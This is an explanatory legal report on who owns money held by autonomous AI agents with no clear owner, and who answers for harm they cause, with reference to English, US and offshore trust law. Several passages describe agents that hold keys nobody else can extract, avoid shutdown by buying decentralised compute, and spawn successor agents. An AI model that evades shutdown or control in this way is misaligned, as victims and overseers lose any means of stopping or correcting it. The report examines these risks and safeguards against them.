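# Who answers for money held by AI agents that have no clear owner

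## How an AI agent comes to hold money that no one clearly owns

An AI agent is software that uses artificial intelligence to pursue a goal without a person approving each action. Some agents control digital money, which they trade on markets, spend on computing power or receive as payment for services. The law allows only legal persons, such as human beings and companies, to own property, owe debts, sue and be sued. An AI agent is not a legal person in English or American law, so the money it controls belongs to somebody else or to nobody.

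The person who answers for an AI agent's money is usually easy to identify. A maker built the agent, an operator runs it or set it running (the two may be the same person), and one of them takes the profits. An agent is ownerless when nobody can identify a living person or existing legal entity as its owner or operator. It may keep trading, and the people it harms have no obvious person to sue. Legal answers include searching harder for a responsible person, making the people behind a company pay its debts, and giving the money to a trustee, to the state or to whoever first takes control of the agent. A few would let the agent run a company of its own.

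### Wallets and keys

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin exist as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers keep in identical copies. Each sum is recorded at an address, and the network moves it only on an instruction signed with that address's private key, a long secret number. A wallet is the device or program that stores keys and signs with them. Many wallets come with a seed phrase, a list of words that lets anyone who learns it rebuild the wallet elsewhere. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that anyone who generates a pair of keys can begin transacting, while a bank asks for government documents that an agent cannot obtain.

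An agent's independence therefore depends heavily on who has the key. Often an exchange or a professional custodian keeps it and carries out instructions from a customer or the customer's software. DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), a law firm's summary of expert guidance for English courts, classes this as delegated control. The agent can request a payment, but the company holding the key can refuse it.

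Other designs share the power to sign between the agent's software and a person. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes wallets that split the key material into shares, typically across the user's device, a service provider and a recovery channel, so that the agent prepares a transaction and the user approves it.

No single share is enough to sign with. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, instead runs eight checks on every payment, including a size limit and a list of approved recipients, and sends any payment that fails a check to a person's device for approval. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) likewise recommends spending caps and emergency revocation, because a plain private key gives whoever has it unlimited power. These safeguards assume that the person is still there. If the person dies, payments within the limits can continue, but no one approves the rest.

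The hardest case is a key that only the agent can use. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. An agent running inside one can generate its own key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) says that no one, including the person who deployed the agent, can then extract the key, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. The paper is speculative design, set partly in 2035, but it cites an existing example of this arrangement, Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents have their own wallets and pay their running costs from what they earn.

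Even this agent runs on servers that their administrators can switch off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a wallet lets an agent transact without human approval but does not ensure that it keeps running if someone tries to stop it. Switching off the machine may also destroy the only copy of the wallet's key, which would leave the money at its address permanently. Hu and Fangting expect agents to avoid being shut down by buying computing power from decentralised networks, which no single administrator controls.

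### Stablecoins and exchange accounts

The same key gives more power over some assets than over others. Bitcoin has no issuer, so no company can block a coin. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep its price equal to an ordinary currency's, usually the dollar's. Some issuers can freeze the tokens at an address no matter who has the key. Hu and Fangting count such freezes among the few ways to contain an agent that nobody can switch off.

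With an exchange account, the exchange holds the keys. The agent has only login details, and the exchange can refuse to act on them. Under the guidance that DLA Piper summarises, knowing the password to a bank account is likewise not genuine control, because deleting the entry in the bank's ledger would not cancel the bank's debt to its customer. What an exchange customer owns depends on the terms. If the exchange holds the coins on trust, the customer has an interest in the coins themselves. Otherwise, the customer may have only a claim against the exchange. The Law Commission's *Digital Assets* (2025), a summary of proposals from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, accepts that trusts can support many such arrangements but rejects a general presumption that one exists.

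### Control and title

Control is the practical power to move an asset, and title is legal ownership of it. One person can have title while another has control. In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor*, the High Court judge Cotter (2026) dealt with a man whose ownership of about 2,323 bitcoin nobody disputed. In August 2023 someone moved the coins without his consent, so he kept title but lost control to whoever had the new keys. By the time of the judgment the coins were at 71 other addresses, and their value had ranged between £160 million and £180 million during the case.

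The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirmed that, in English law, a thing such as a digital asset can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim against someone. The Act does not determine who owns a particular asset. The Law Commission treats control as a fact about how a technology works, which is part of the legal analysis but does not settle the result.

An agent can therefore have complete control and still have no title. *AI and the Law* (2025), a Law Commission discussion paper, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that commonly includes the ability to own property, and AI systems do not have it. The law could change. Legal systems have granted forms of personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, and the paper floats the same for AI as a "perhaps radical" option. American law starts from the same place: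 AI can manage assets but cannot own them, writes the lawyer Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*

### Who owns what someone pays to an agent

If a stranger pays an AI agent $1,000 in bitcoin for a market analysis, the agent controls the money but cannot own it, so there are four other possible owners.

The payer could argue that they still own the money, but the argument is weak. The Law Commission concludes that a person can transfer title to a crypto-token outside the blockchain by a change of control with the necessary intention. If a similar test governs ordinary payments, a payer who meant to pay only the agent intended a transfer to something that cannot receive title. But the payer meant to part with the money and got the analysis in return, and most people who pay a machine mean to pay whoever is behind it.

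The maker's claim rests on accession, the doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of the thing most prominently connected with it. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Fagan (2026) applies the doctrine to a hypothetical company, Parent, whose agent has a general instruction to make a profit. The agent sets up its own business without telling Parent and sells medical software. Fagan would give the proceeds to Parent, because the agent could do nothing without Parent's original work and because companies will invest less in agents whose earnings they cannot keep. He concedes that the analogy is weak because a calf depends on its mother and crops depend on the soil, while an agent can run indefinitely, far from its creator and on work unrelated to the creator's own.

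Accession favours the agent's owner, though, and a maker who has sold the agent no longer owns it. A firm that sells trading software, for example, has no claim on its customers' gains. When the maker and operator are different people, the operator usually has the better case, because the operator funded the wallet, set the goal and paid for the computing. The agent is then a tool, and the money it takes in belongs to the operator, just as the coins in a vending machine belong to the business that runs it.

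The remaining possibility is that no one legally owns the money. Fagan attributes a version of this view to the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested in 2023 that people own the agents they create on purpose but not the agents that those agents create unprompted. Cowen did not welcome this result, because untaxed agents would undercut both human workers and taxed agents. Fagan rejects the view whenever the creator can be traced. An operator who still exists and is known seems to have the strongest claim to the money. Ownership is harder to settle when the operator is gone or unknown.

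### Four routes to ownerlessness

An agent's owner may die or, if a company, be dissolved. The blockchain doesn't record the event, no key expires, and the agent keeps paying its bills. When a person dies, their property passes to new owners under a will or the rules of inheritance, but heirs who have no key, or have never heard of the agent, are in much the same position as the man with the missing bitcoin. When a company is dissolved, the owner no longer exists. Fagan would treat an agent as open to capture if its maker's dissolution has made it untraceable. Under English law, a dissolved company's property generally passes to the Crown as bona vacantia.

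An owner may also hide. Fagan describes a creator who builds an agent with no identifying information and has it support itself through an anonymous cryptocurrency address. Someone still has title and may be collecting the profits. The agent looks like an independent business, which helps its owner avoid tax and liability. It counts as ownerless only because nobody can identify the owner, so new evidence could change its status.

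An owner can do the same thing more openly by renouncing the agent. Fagan reports that Cowen worried people would program an agent to serve them, give up ownership and enjoy its services tax-free. An owner who makes such a declaration but keeps a copy of the key gives up little. The declaration is more significant if only the agent can sign, because the former owner has then given up control as well as any claim to title.

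Finally, a person may never have known that the agent existed, because another agent created it. Spore.fun's agents already produce successors. Fagan insists that every chain of agents leads back to a human being, since algorithms do not appear spontaneously, but the chain can be long. Fagan imagines a company making an algorithm in 2025 that creates another a hundred years later. Fagan would make the company the owner if it still exists and the link is visible. That rule cannot be applied without records of the link.

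### The test agent

This report compares the legal answers using an invented case in which a trading agent controls $3.0 million and causes strangers to lose $5.0 million.

| What the agent controls | Amount | Who can move it | Who else can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stablecoin | $1.8 million | The agent, with its key | The issuer |
| Bitcoin | $0.9 million | The agent, with a key no one else has | No issuer or custodian |
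| A balance at a US exchange | $0.3 million | The exchange, on the agent's instructions | The exchange |

In version A, an English company made the agent. The company no longer exists, but its two founders are known. In version B, no one ever identifies a maker. Exchanges ordinarily ask customers who they are, so version B assumes that the details on the exchange account can't be traced to anyone.

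Any answer has to address who pays for the harm and who oversees the agent. The agent's money falls $2.0 million short of the loss, so if victims can recover only from that money, they will get at most 60 cents in the dollar, before any costs. Someone also has to notice when the agent's behaviour changes. Hu and Fangting argue that change is likely once an owner has gone, as the agent's memory accumulates and newer models replace old ones with nobody checking the results.

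Shutting down an AI agent takes both legal authority and practical means, which different people may have. For example, a court can order a shutdown without having access to the server, and the hosting company that can cut the power may not know whether it has the right to. Stopping the software and freezing the money are also separate steps. A stopped agent can still have money in its wallet, and an agent that has run out of money can start again when anyone sends it more.

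## The view that a responsible person can always be found

Some people argue that there are no ownerless AI agents. They see an agent as a tool, and hold whoever made it, ran it or profited from it responsible for its acts. Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma legislator quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would".

The view has better arguments than the comparison with a hammer, which doesn't fit software that trades all night without instructions. Liability compensates victims and gives people a reason to take care. An agent's maker can test it before release, limit its spending and keep a way to stop it, and will probably do these things more carefully if the maker has to pay for the agent's mistakes. In *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen quotes the researcher Shruti Rajagopalan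 as saying that AI can act intelligently, but "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates".

Legal history also supports the view. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Rajagopalan argues that companies, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent with legal status would need such a person too. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that courts can get the practical benefits of AI personhood by attributing an AI system's conduct to people.

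### English law after the July 2026 statement

In a legal statement of 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, explained how English law would do this. The statement covers harm that nobody intended. It does not bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to consider it, and they have very few decided cases to guide them.

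The taskforce starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for a careless van driver. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person who can commit a wrong. An employer still answers for an employee who uses AI carelessly, but someone harmed by the software's own decisions must usually show that a person broke a contract or was personally at fault.

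Contracts settle most disputes between the businesses that build, sell and use an AI system. Someone without a contract normally has to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused them a foreseeable loss. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks careless users and the developers of narrow applications are the most likely to be liable. Developers of general-purpose models, which other firms build products on, are less exposed because they cannot foresee every use.

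Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An independent decision by someone else can break the link between a careless act and the harm. For example, a knife manufacturer does not pay for a stabbing. The taskforce treats a criminal's misuse of AI in much the same way, but it does not extend this reasoning to an AI system's own acts, where doing so could leave nobody responsible.

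The taskforce does not promise that somebody will always pay. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce concedes that courts may struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous systems unless they develop the existing law. Its statement also leaves out the economic torts, claims for deliberate interference with someone's business or financial interests, which some victims of a trading agent might want to rely on.

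### American law and the excuse that the AI did it

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state legislature passed this rule in 2025 as AB 316. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet as opponents of the bill.

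The rule removes one defence but does not create a new claim, so a victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame someone else. A founder who could not argue that the agent acted on its own could still use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when agents from several companies work together. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, imagines one company's agent handing a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. No person chose that combination. Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. As worded, it seems to take the defence from all three. Proof is a more serious problem. Few such systems record what passes between the agents, and without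 those records a court has little basis for dividing the blame.

Other rules depend on what a defendant intended or knew. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape these rules by delegating to software that has no intentions in the human sense. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also judge the people who design, maintain and use the program by what a reasonable person would have done, whatever those people had in mind.

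Their argument depends on why the law considers real intentions at all. In American defamation law, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule would scare people out of saying true and useful things. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no liberty to protect and cannot be afraid to speak. But the people who deploy it do have something to lose, and a demanding standard could discourage them from deploying useful agents as well as harmful ones.

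Ayres and Balkin would hold someone who uses an AI program liable for it much as an employer is liable for an employee. They would also hold people liable for carelessly training or supervising a program, or for hosting it for others without making it reasonably safe. The comparison with employment extends liability further than the English taskforce would. Under it, a victim might win by showing that an agent's trades fell below the standard expected of a human trader, without identifying a separate mistake by its operator. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes this extension of employers' liability to AI agents as plausible, but it is not settled law.

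### Liability for defective software

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took care. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies to AI only as part of a physical product, such as a driverless car. The test agent is pure software, so its victims could not claim under the Act. The Law Commission is reviewing this limit. Freshfields reports that, until the law changes, the taskforce's position is that if no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means on the victims.

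The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can claim against the importer or certain other businesses in the supply chain. If none of them can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it names its supplier within a month. The directive therefore gives businesses a reason to know where their software came from. It has much less effect on an agent that someone releases anonymously and free of charge, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

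Even a traceable manufacturer would owe the test agent's victims nothing under the directive if their losses were purely financial. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in court, but later dropped it.

### State laws against AI personhood

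Several American states have written part of the tool view into law by declaring that AI cannot be a legal person. Idaho did this in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March by 94 votes to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action on it after 21 April.

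Ohio's bill, House Bill 469, has been before a House committee since October 2025. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers were unlikely to pass AI regulations before their December deadline. The bill does, however, specify who is responsible as well as who is not. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would attribute all the assets an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The owner or user who directed the system would answer for any harm. Owners would have to supervise any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or safety.

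On paper, this would rule out money that belongs to nobody. But it would not settle a dispute between a developer and an operator, because the wording covers both, and it would not help victims when no one can identify the owner. Personhood would not solve that problem either. Rajagopalan argues that, on its own, it would provide "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". A victim could name the agent in a claim, but nobody would be there to answer it and the victim would have no way to stop the agent.

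### Suing the founders in version A

With the company gone, the test agent's victims in version A would seek compensation from the company's two founders. The victims have no contract with the founders, so they would have to sue for negligence.

The duty of care is the hardest part of the claim. Trading losses are usually purely financial, and English courts rarely make people protect strangers from such losses. The main exception, from the House of Lords decision in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), is for defendants who have assumed responsibility towards the claimant, for instance by giving advice they know the claimant will rely on. The founders never dealt with the victims, and they can also argue that any responsibility was the company's. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords refused to make a managing director pay for his company's negligent advice, because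 he had not personally assumed responsibility for it.

The victims could reply that the founders created a source of danger. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce considers it "not impossible" for a developer to be liable on this basis if it builds a system without suitable safeguards and knows what harm misuse could cause, though the taskforce expects such cases to be rare. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal allowed a claim over the sale of a ship for scrap to continue against a shipbroker who knew the ship was likely to end up in Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards. Like the broker, the founders let go of something that could harm people they would never meet. But the claim in *Begum* was about a worker's death, and the court decided only that a duty was arguable.

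The case for holding founders responsible would be stronger if they kept control of the agent by updating it. In *Tulip Trading* (2023), the Court of Appeal found it arguable that the developers of bitcoin software owed duties to people who said thieves had taken their coins, because the developers controlled the software through their updates. This reasoning could reward founders who abandon an agent early, although A&O Shearman point out that failing to issue a needed update can itself be careless.

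If the court finds a duty, the victims must show what a reasonable founder would have done differently. Obvious examples are setting spending limits, adding emergency controls and keeping a copy of the agent's key. Lawyers would compare the founder's precautions with what other developers were doing at the time. This can favour defendants. According to an essay in Noema, American law holds developers liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A founder who followed a careless industry's normal practice might therefore have a defence, though courts can decide that the practice itself was unreasonable.

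### Dissolving the company while the agent runs

The founders may have dissolved the company deliberately or stopped filing documents until the registrar struck it off. In either case, the victims would argue that no reasonable person leaves a running agent unsupervised with millions of dollars. The founders could have switched it off first or sold it to someone willing to supervise it.

The founders have a good answer to the simplest version of this argument. English law does not generally make people liable for failing to prevent harm, and closing a company is lawful. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors who apply to have a company struck off must notify its creditors, including those who will be owed money only if some future event happens. But people the agent has not yet harmed may have no claim of any kind at that point, so the founders would have no one to notify. The Act also preserves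 any liability that directors already have when the company is dissolved, but it does not create new liability.

The claim is stronger if it rests on the founders' earlier conduct as well as the dissolution. Suppose the founders built the agent, knew it was still trading, had the password to its server and closed the company without stopping it. They would have created the risk and then removed the only organisation managing it, when they could have ended the risk in minutes. A court could reasonably call that a breach if it had already found that the founders personally owed a duty. If the founders had no way to stop the agent by then, their mistake was to build it that way, and the dissolution adds little to the claim. No reported English case seems to have decided the point.

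Causation is easier to prove in the first situation, since the agent could not have made the losing trades if the founders had switched it off. A claim about bad design is harder, because the victims must show that a better design would have avoided the loss. The records they need may have disappeared with the company, although a court can draw inferences against defendants who failed to keep records. In some cases, a court also accepts proof that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage alongside others. The founders can more plausibly say that the agent's latest behaviour was unforeseeable if it has run alone for five years and replaced its underlying model twice.

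The victims have an arguable claim but probably not a strong one, mainly because their losses are financial. Even if they win, they may not recover the full $5.0 million. The founders might be unable to pay, and the agent's $3.0 million is not theirs to hand over, since any of it that belonged to the company would generally have passed to the Crown. A court could order the founders to help stop the agent, but that would achieve little if they no longer had access to it.

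### Version B, where there is no defendant

Rajagopalan tested whether agency, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence or strict liability could apply to agents like the one in version B, with no identifiable developer or deployer. All five failed because there was no responsible person. California's statute does not help either, because it limits what a defendant may argue and these cases have no defendant.

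Supporters of the tool view can answer that a person must exist somewhere, and they are very likely right, but that does little to help the victims. Cowen and co-author Sonia Farrell Pearson call an agent "untethered" when there is no meaningful or practical way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Their examples include a maker in North Korea, a shell company with no money and a model that someone has merged with another developer's. In each case someone set events in motion, but a court may be unable to identify the person, reach them or get money from them.

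A better answer is to look beyond the maker to the companies the test agent relies on. It needs a server and probably a model from a large developer, and it has an account at an exchange. Ayres and Balkin's rule for hosts could apply to a hosting company that had good reason to know the agent was causing harm. But that company may have known nothing about the agent until the victims complained, and by then most of the $5.0 million could be gone. The model's developer is wealthier but a less likely defendant, given how the English taskforce treats general-purpose models. Liability for hosts could do more to limit later losses, because it gives a company that has been warned a reason to switch the agent off.

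### Strict liability and a compensation fund

Defenders of the view could propose to fill these gaps with strict liability, under which a defendant pays for certain harms without proof of carelessness. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which carry a high risk even when people take reasonable care. A statute could extend it to anyone who releases an agent that can spend money without approval. In version A, the victims would no longer have to prove that the founders were careless. The statute would have to cover financial losses. It would also have to apply to the founders personally, since otherwise only the dissolved company would be liable.

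Strict liability still needs a defendant, so version B also calls for a compensation fund. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau already compensates people injured by drivers whom nobody can trace. Every insurer that sells compulsory motor cover must belong to the Bureau and pay a levy, and insurers pass the cost on to their customers. The EU's product liability directive similarly allows member states to use or create compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover damages because the liable business is insolvent or no longer exists, or because no business can be held liable.

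A fund for AI agents would first need contributors. Motor insurance works because cars have number plates and owners must insure them. Agents have nothing comparable, and AI Frontiers' *We need better infrastructure* reports that the systems for identifying and tracking them do not yet exist. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register of agents. Rajagopalan would add requirements for verification, financial responsibility, tracing and suspension, borrowing from the rules for ships, aircraft and lorries. A register could also support capital and insurance requirements. However, an anonymous maker would not register. One response is to penalise companies that sell computing power or payment services to unregistered agents, an approach Broughel examines critically in *Operation chokepoint for AI agents*. The state could instead charge the fund's levy directly to exchanges, hosting companies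 and model developers, which are easier to find than agents. Careful businesses would then pay for the harm done by anonymous ones, much as insured drivers pay for hit-and-run accidents.

The fund would also need a test for which losses to cover. A blockchain records that a key was used, but not whether a person or an AI agent used it. If victims had to prove that an agent was responsible, many honest claims would fail. Without that requirement, the fund would become general insurance against cryptocurrency theft and fraud, and would cost far more. False claims would be a particular danger, because an agent's hidden owner could have it lose money to a friend or to another of the owner's wallets and then claim compensation. The Motor Insurers' Bureau limits a similar risk by restricting claims for property damage when nobody has identified the vehicle. A fund for trading losses could not do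 the same, because the whole claim is for financial loss. It would need investigators, a cap on each payment and probably a rule that victims bear part of the loss.

Finally, the fund needs a right to recover what it pays out. In version B, it could pay the victims their full $5.0 million and take over their claims. If a court then gave it the stablecoins and the exchange balance, it would get back $2.1 million. It could not recover the $0.9 million in bitcoin without the agent's key, so the levy payers would have to cover at least $2.9 million, plus costs. A fund pays for harm that has already happened. Unless someone also has the authority and the means to shut the agent down, the agent can keep trading with whatever money it has left, and the levy payers could soon face another bill.

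## Purpose trusts: a trustee holds the money and an enforcer watches

An owner who expects to die, retire or close a company can arrange for someone else to take charge of an AI agent. In countries with English-style law, the usual tool is a trust, which has three roles. A settlor puts property into the trust. A trustee takes legal title to the property but must use it as the trust deed directs. A beneficiary receives the benefit of the property and can take the trustee to court for misusing it. A trust can outlast its settlor. For example, if a grandmother leaves money on trust for her grandson's education, the trustee's duties continue after her death, and the grandson has a strong reason to check the accounts.

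An AI agent cannot be a beneficiary, because it cannot sue. A trust to keep an agent running is therefore a trust for a purpose, with no beneficiary who can take the trustee to court. English law does not recognise most trusts of this kind. Several other places accept them if someone, usually called an enforcer, can make the trustee carry out the purpose.

### Why English law wants a beneficiary

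The English rule comes from *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a dispute over a will. A woman had left the rest of her estate to the bishop to spend on such "objects of benevolence and liberality" as he approved. The judge, Sir William Grant, held that the trust was void, and her relatives took the money. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, a paper for tax advisers, gives his reason: "There must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance." If nobody can enforce the trust, the trustee can do anything with the money and effectively owns it. Charities are exempt from the rule because the Attorney General can enforce their trusts on the public's behalf.

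A trust with no beneficiary can fail even if its purposes are good. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), the High Court struck down a trust of nearly all the shares in the company that published *The Observer*. The trust's purposes included good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. The judge objected that these purposes were too vague and that nobody could enforce them.

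English judges have made a few exceptions, mostly for graves and pets. In *Re Dean* (1889), the court upheld a gift of £750 a year to look after a dead man's horses and hounds. The trustees were free to spend the money on the animals, but no one could force them to. In *Re Endacott* (1960), the Court of Appeal refused to add to these exceptions, so an English court is unlikely to make one for software.

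In *Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969), the judge upheld a trust of land that a company had provided as a sports ground for its employees, because the employees benefited directly and could go to court themselves. By the same reasoning, a trust to run a translation agent for the members of a patients' association might be valid. The test agent trades for profit and has no such group of users, so the decision does not support a trust to run it.

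### How statutes supply an enforcer

The Cayman Islands, a British territory with a large trust industry, changed the rule by statute in 1997 by introducing the STAR trust (Special Trusts Alternative Regime). Under Part VIII of the *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020), a STAR trust can be for people, purposes or both, and the purposes need only be lawful and not contrary to public policy. The settlor must create the trust in writing and state that Part VIII applies. Only an enforcer can sue to make the trustee carry out the trust, so people who benefit from it cannot sue unless the deed or a court has made them enforcers.

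An enforcer can inspect the trust's documents, demand information and pursue a trustee who misuses the money. Unless the deed provides otherwise, the enforcer must also act responsibly and aim to see the trust carried out properly. According to the offshore law firm Ogier, the trustee, another enforcer or someone the deed authorises can take a bad enforcer to court.

Chambers and Partners' *STAR Trusts* describes a Cayman judgment of April 2024, *AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited*, which confirmed that an enforcer can ask the court to approve a momentous decision in advance. This could help an enforcer who wants to switch off a profitable agent but fears being blamed for the lost income.

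If no suitable enforcer is left, for example because the last one died or quit, the trustee must apply to the court within 30 days. A trustee who knowingly fails to do so commits an offence and can be fined up to 10,000 Cayman dollars. The trustee must be, or include, a licensed trust company, unless the court allows otherwise. These rules are the best feature of the STAR trust for an AI agent, because they put a regulated business in charge and require it to tell the court when nobody is watching it.

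In Jersey, the trust deed must provide for an enforcer and a replacement, and the enforcer cannot also be a trustee. In Bermuda, the Supreme Court can hear applications to enforce the trust from a trustee, a person the deed appoints, the settlor (unless the deed excludes this) or anyone else with a sufficient interest. If none of them is able and willing to act, the Attorney General can apply.

Delaware allows a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment". In August 2025, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* clarified the enforcer's position. Unless the deed provides otherwise, an enforcer is now a fiduciary, someone who must put the trust ahead of their own interests. Anyone who accepts the job also submits to Delaware's courts. If no enforcer is left, the state's Court of Chancery can appoint one.

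A second Delaware act, which the governor signed in July 2026, was meant to make vacancies easier to fill. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) explains that beneficiaries can now appoint a new trustee or enforcer by unanimous consent if the deed has no working procedure. A trust that exists only to run an AI agent has no beneficiaries to consent, so it still needs a working succession clause or a court to fill the vacancy.

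Many American states use the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that each state can adapt. Two of its sections, which the Kansas Judicial Council sets out with their official comments, allow purpose trusts. Section 408 allows a trust to care for an animal that is alive during the settlor's lifetime, and the trust ends when the last such animal dies. Section 409 covers other non-charitable purposes and has a suggested limit of 21 years. Under both sections, the court can appoint an enforcer if the deed does not name one.

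Section 408, the pet rule, covers only animals, so an AI agent would come under section 409 and its time limit, even though a dog can't own money or sue its trustee either. Software can also run for ever or copy itself, and it is harder to tell whether its needs are being met than whether a dog has been fed. A court can also remove money that the purpose does not need. If the test agent cost $100,000 a year to run, a judge might ask why it needed $3.0 million and return some of it to the settlor. The founders could answer that the agent needs capital to trade with, but the trust's stated purpose would have to include trading.

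| Law | Who can enforce the trust | If no enforcer is left | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman STAR trust | Enforcers only | The trustee must apply to court within 30 days | None |
| Jersey | An enforcer who is not a trustee | The deed must provide for a replacement | None |
| Bermuda | The deed's appointee, the settlor, a trustee or anyone with a sufficient interest | The Attorney General can apply | None |
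| Delaware, section 3556 | An enforcer; the deed can exclude everyone else | The Court of Chancery can appoint one | None for property such as money and tokens |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 408 | A person named in the deed or chosen by the court | The court can appoint one | Death of the last animal |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | A person named in the deed or chosen by the court | The court can appoint one | 21 years, unless the state chooses another period |

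An English owner can choose one of the foreign laws. The Recognition of Trusts Act 1987 brought into UK law an international convention that defines trusts to include those for "a specified purpose". English courts can still refuse to apply a foreign rule that plainly conflicts with public policy.

### The Cayman foundation company

A foundation company does much the same job as a purpose trust, without a trustee. It can own the agent's wallets and sign contracts in its own name. Unlike an ordinary company, it can carry on with no members. The Cayman Islands' *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)* (2025) allows this if the company's memorandum permits it and the company still has at least one supervisor, who can attend and vote at its general meetings. Ogier describes such companies as potential "ownerless" vehicles, but they still have human directors and a licensed secretary, so an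 agent inside one isn't ownerless in this report's sense.

The supervisor resembles an enforcer, but the founder has to write much of the protection into the company's constitution. By default, a supervisor may also be a director, so one person could run the agent and check their own work. The company has a legal duty to pursue its stated objects only if its memorandum creates the duty and provides for someone to enforce it. If the directors or supervisors disappear, the secretary can normally ask the court to appoint new ones or wind the company up.

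To protect creditors, a foundation company must not give away assets if that would leave it unable to pay its debts as they fall due. It also cannot accept a gift until its secretary has checked for signs of money laundering and terrorist financing. This rule would be awkward to follow if the agent had a public wallet address, since anyone could send it tokens without asking. The company would probably need to keep unexpected tokens in a separate wallet until the secretary had checked them.

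### Setting up a trust for an AI agent

The settlor must own whatever goes into the trust. In version A, the English company owned the test agent, so the company would have to sign the deed before it was dissolved. The two founders could not be settlors because they owned shares in the company but not its bitcoin. The agent could not be the settlor either, because it has no title to the money. The deed should cover the software, the server contract and the exchange account as well as the tokens, because a trustee who owns the money but cannot log in to the server will struggle to stop the agent.

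The trustee then needs control of the coins. A copy of the seed phrase would let the trustee move them, but the founders could still have copies too. It would be safer to move most of the money to a new wallet that needs two signatures out of three, with one key each for the agent, the trustee and an independent custodian. The agent and the trustee could approve large payments together. If the agent stopped responding or misbehaved, the trustee and the custodian could move the money without it. The agent could also have its own small wallet for everyday costs such as computing, topped up by the trustee.

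Only the test agent has the key to its bitcoin, so the founders would need to have the agent send the coins to the new wallet while it still followed their instructions. Otherwise the trustee would have title to the bitcoin under the deed but no way to move it.

The deed's rules for the agent might include a daily spending limit, a list of permitted markets, and a ban on borrowing to trade, since borrowing lets an agent lose more than it has. The trustee should have to approve any change to the agent's underlying model. The deed should also cover any copies the agent makes. If the agent sends trust money to a copy, the trustee may still have a claim to the money, but the copy could have the only key.

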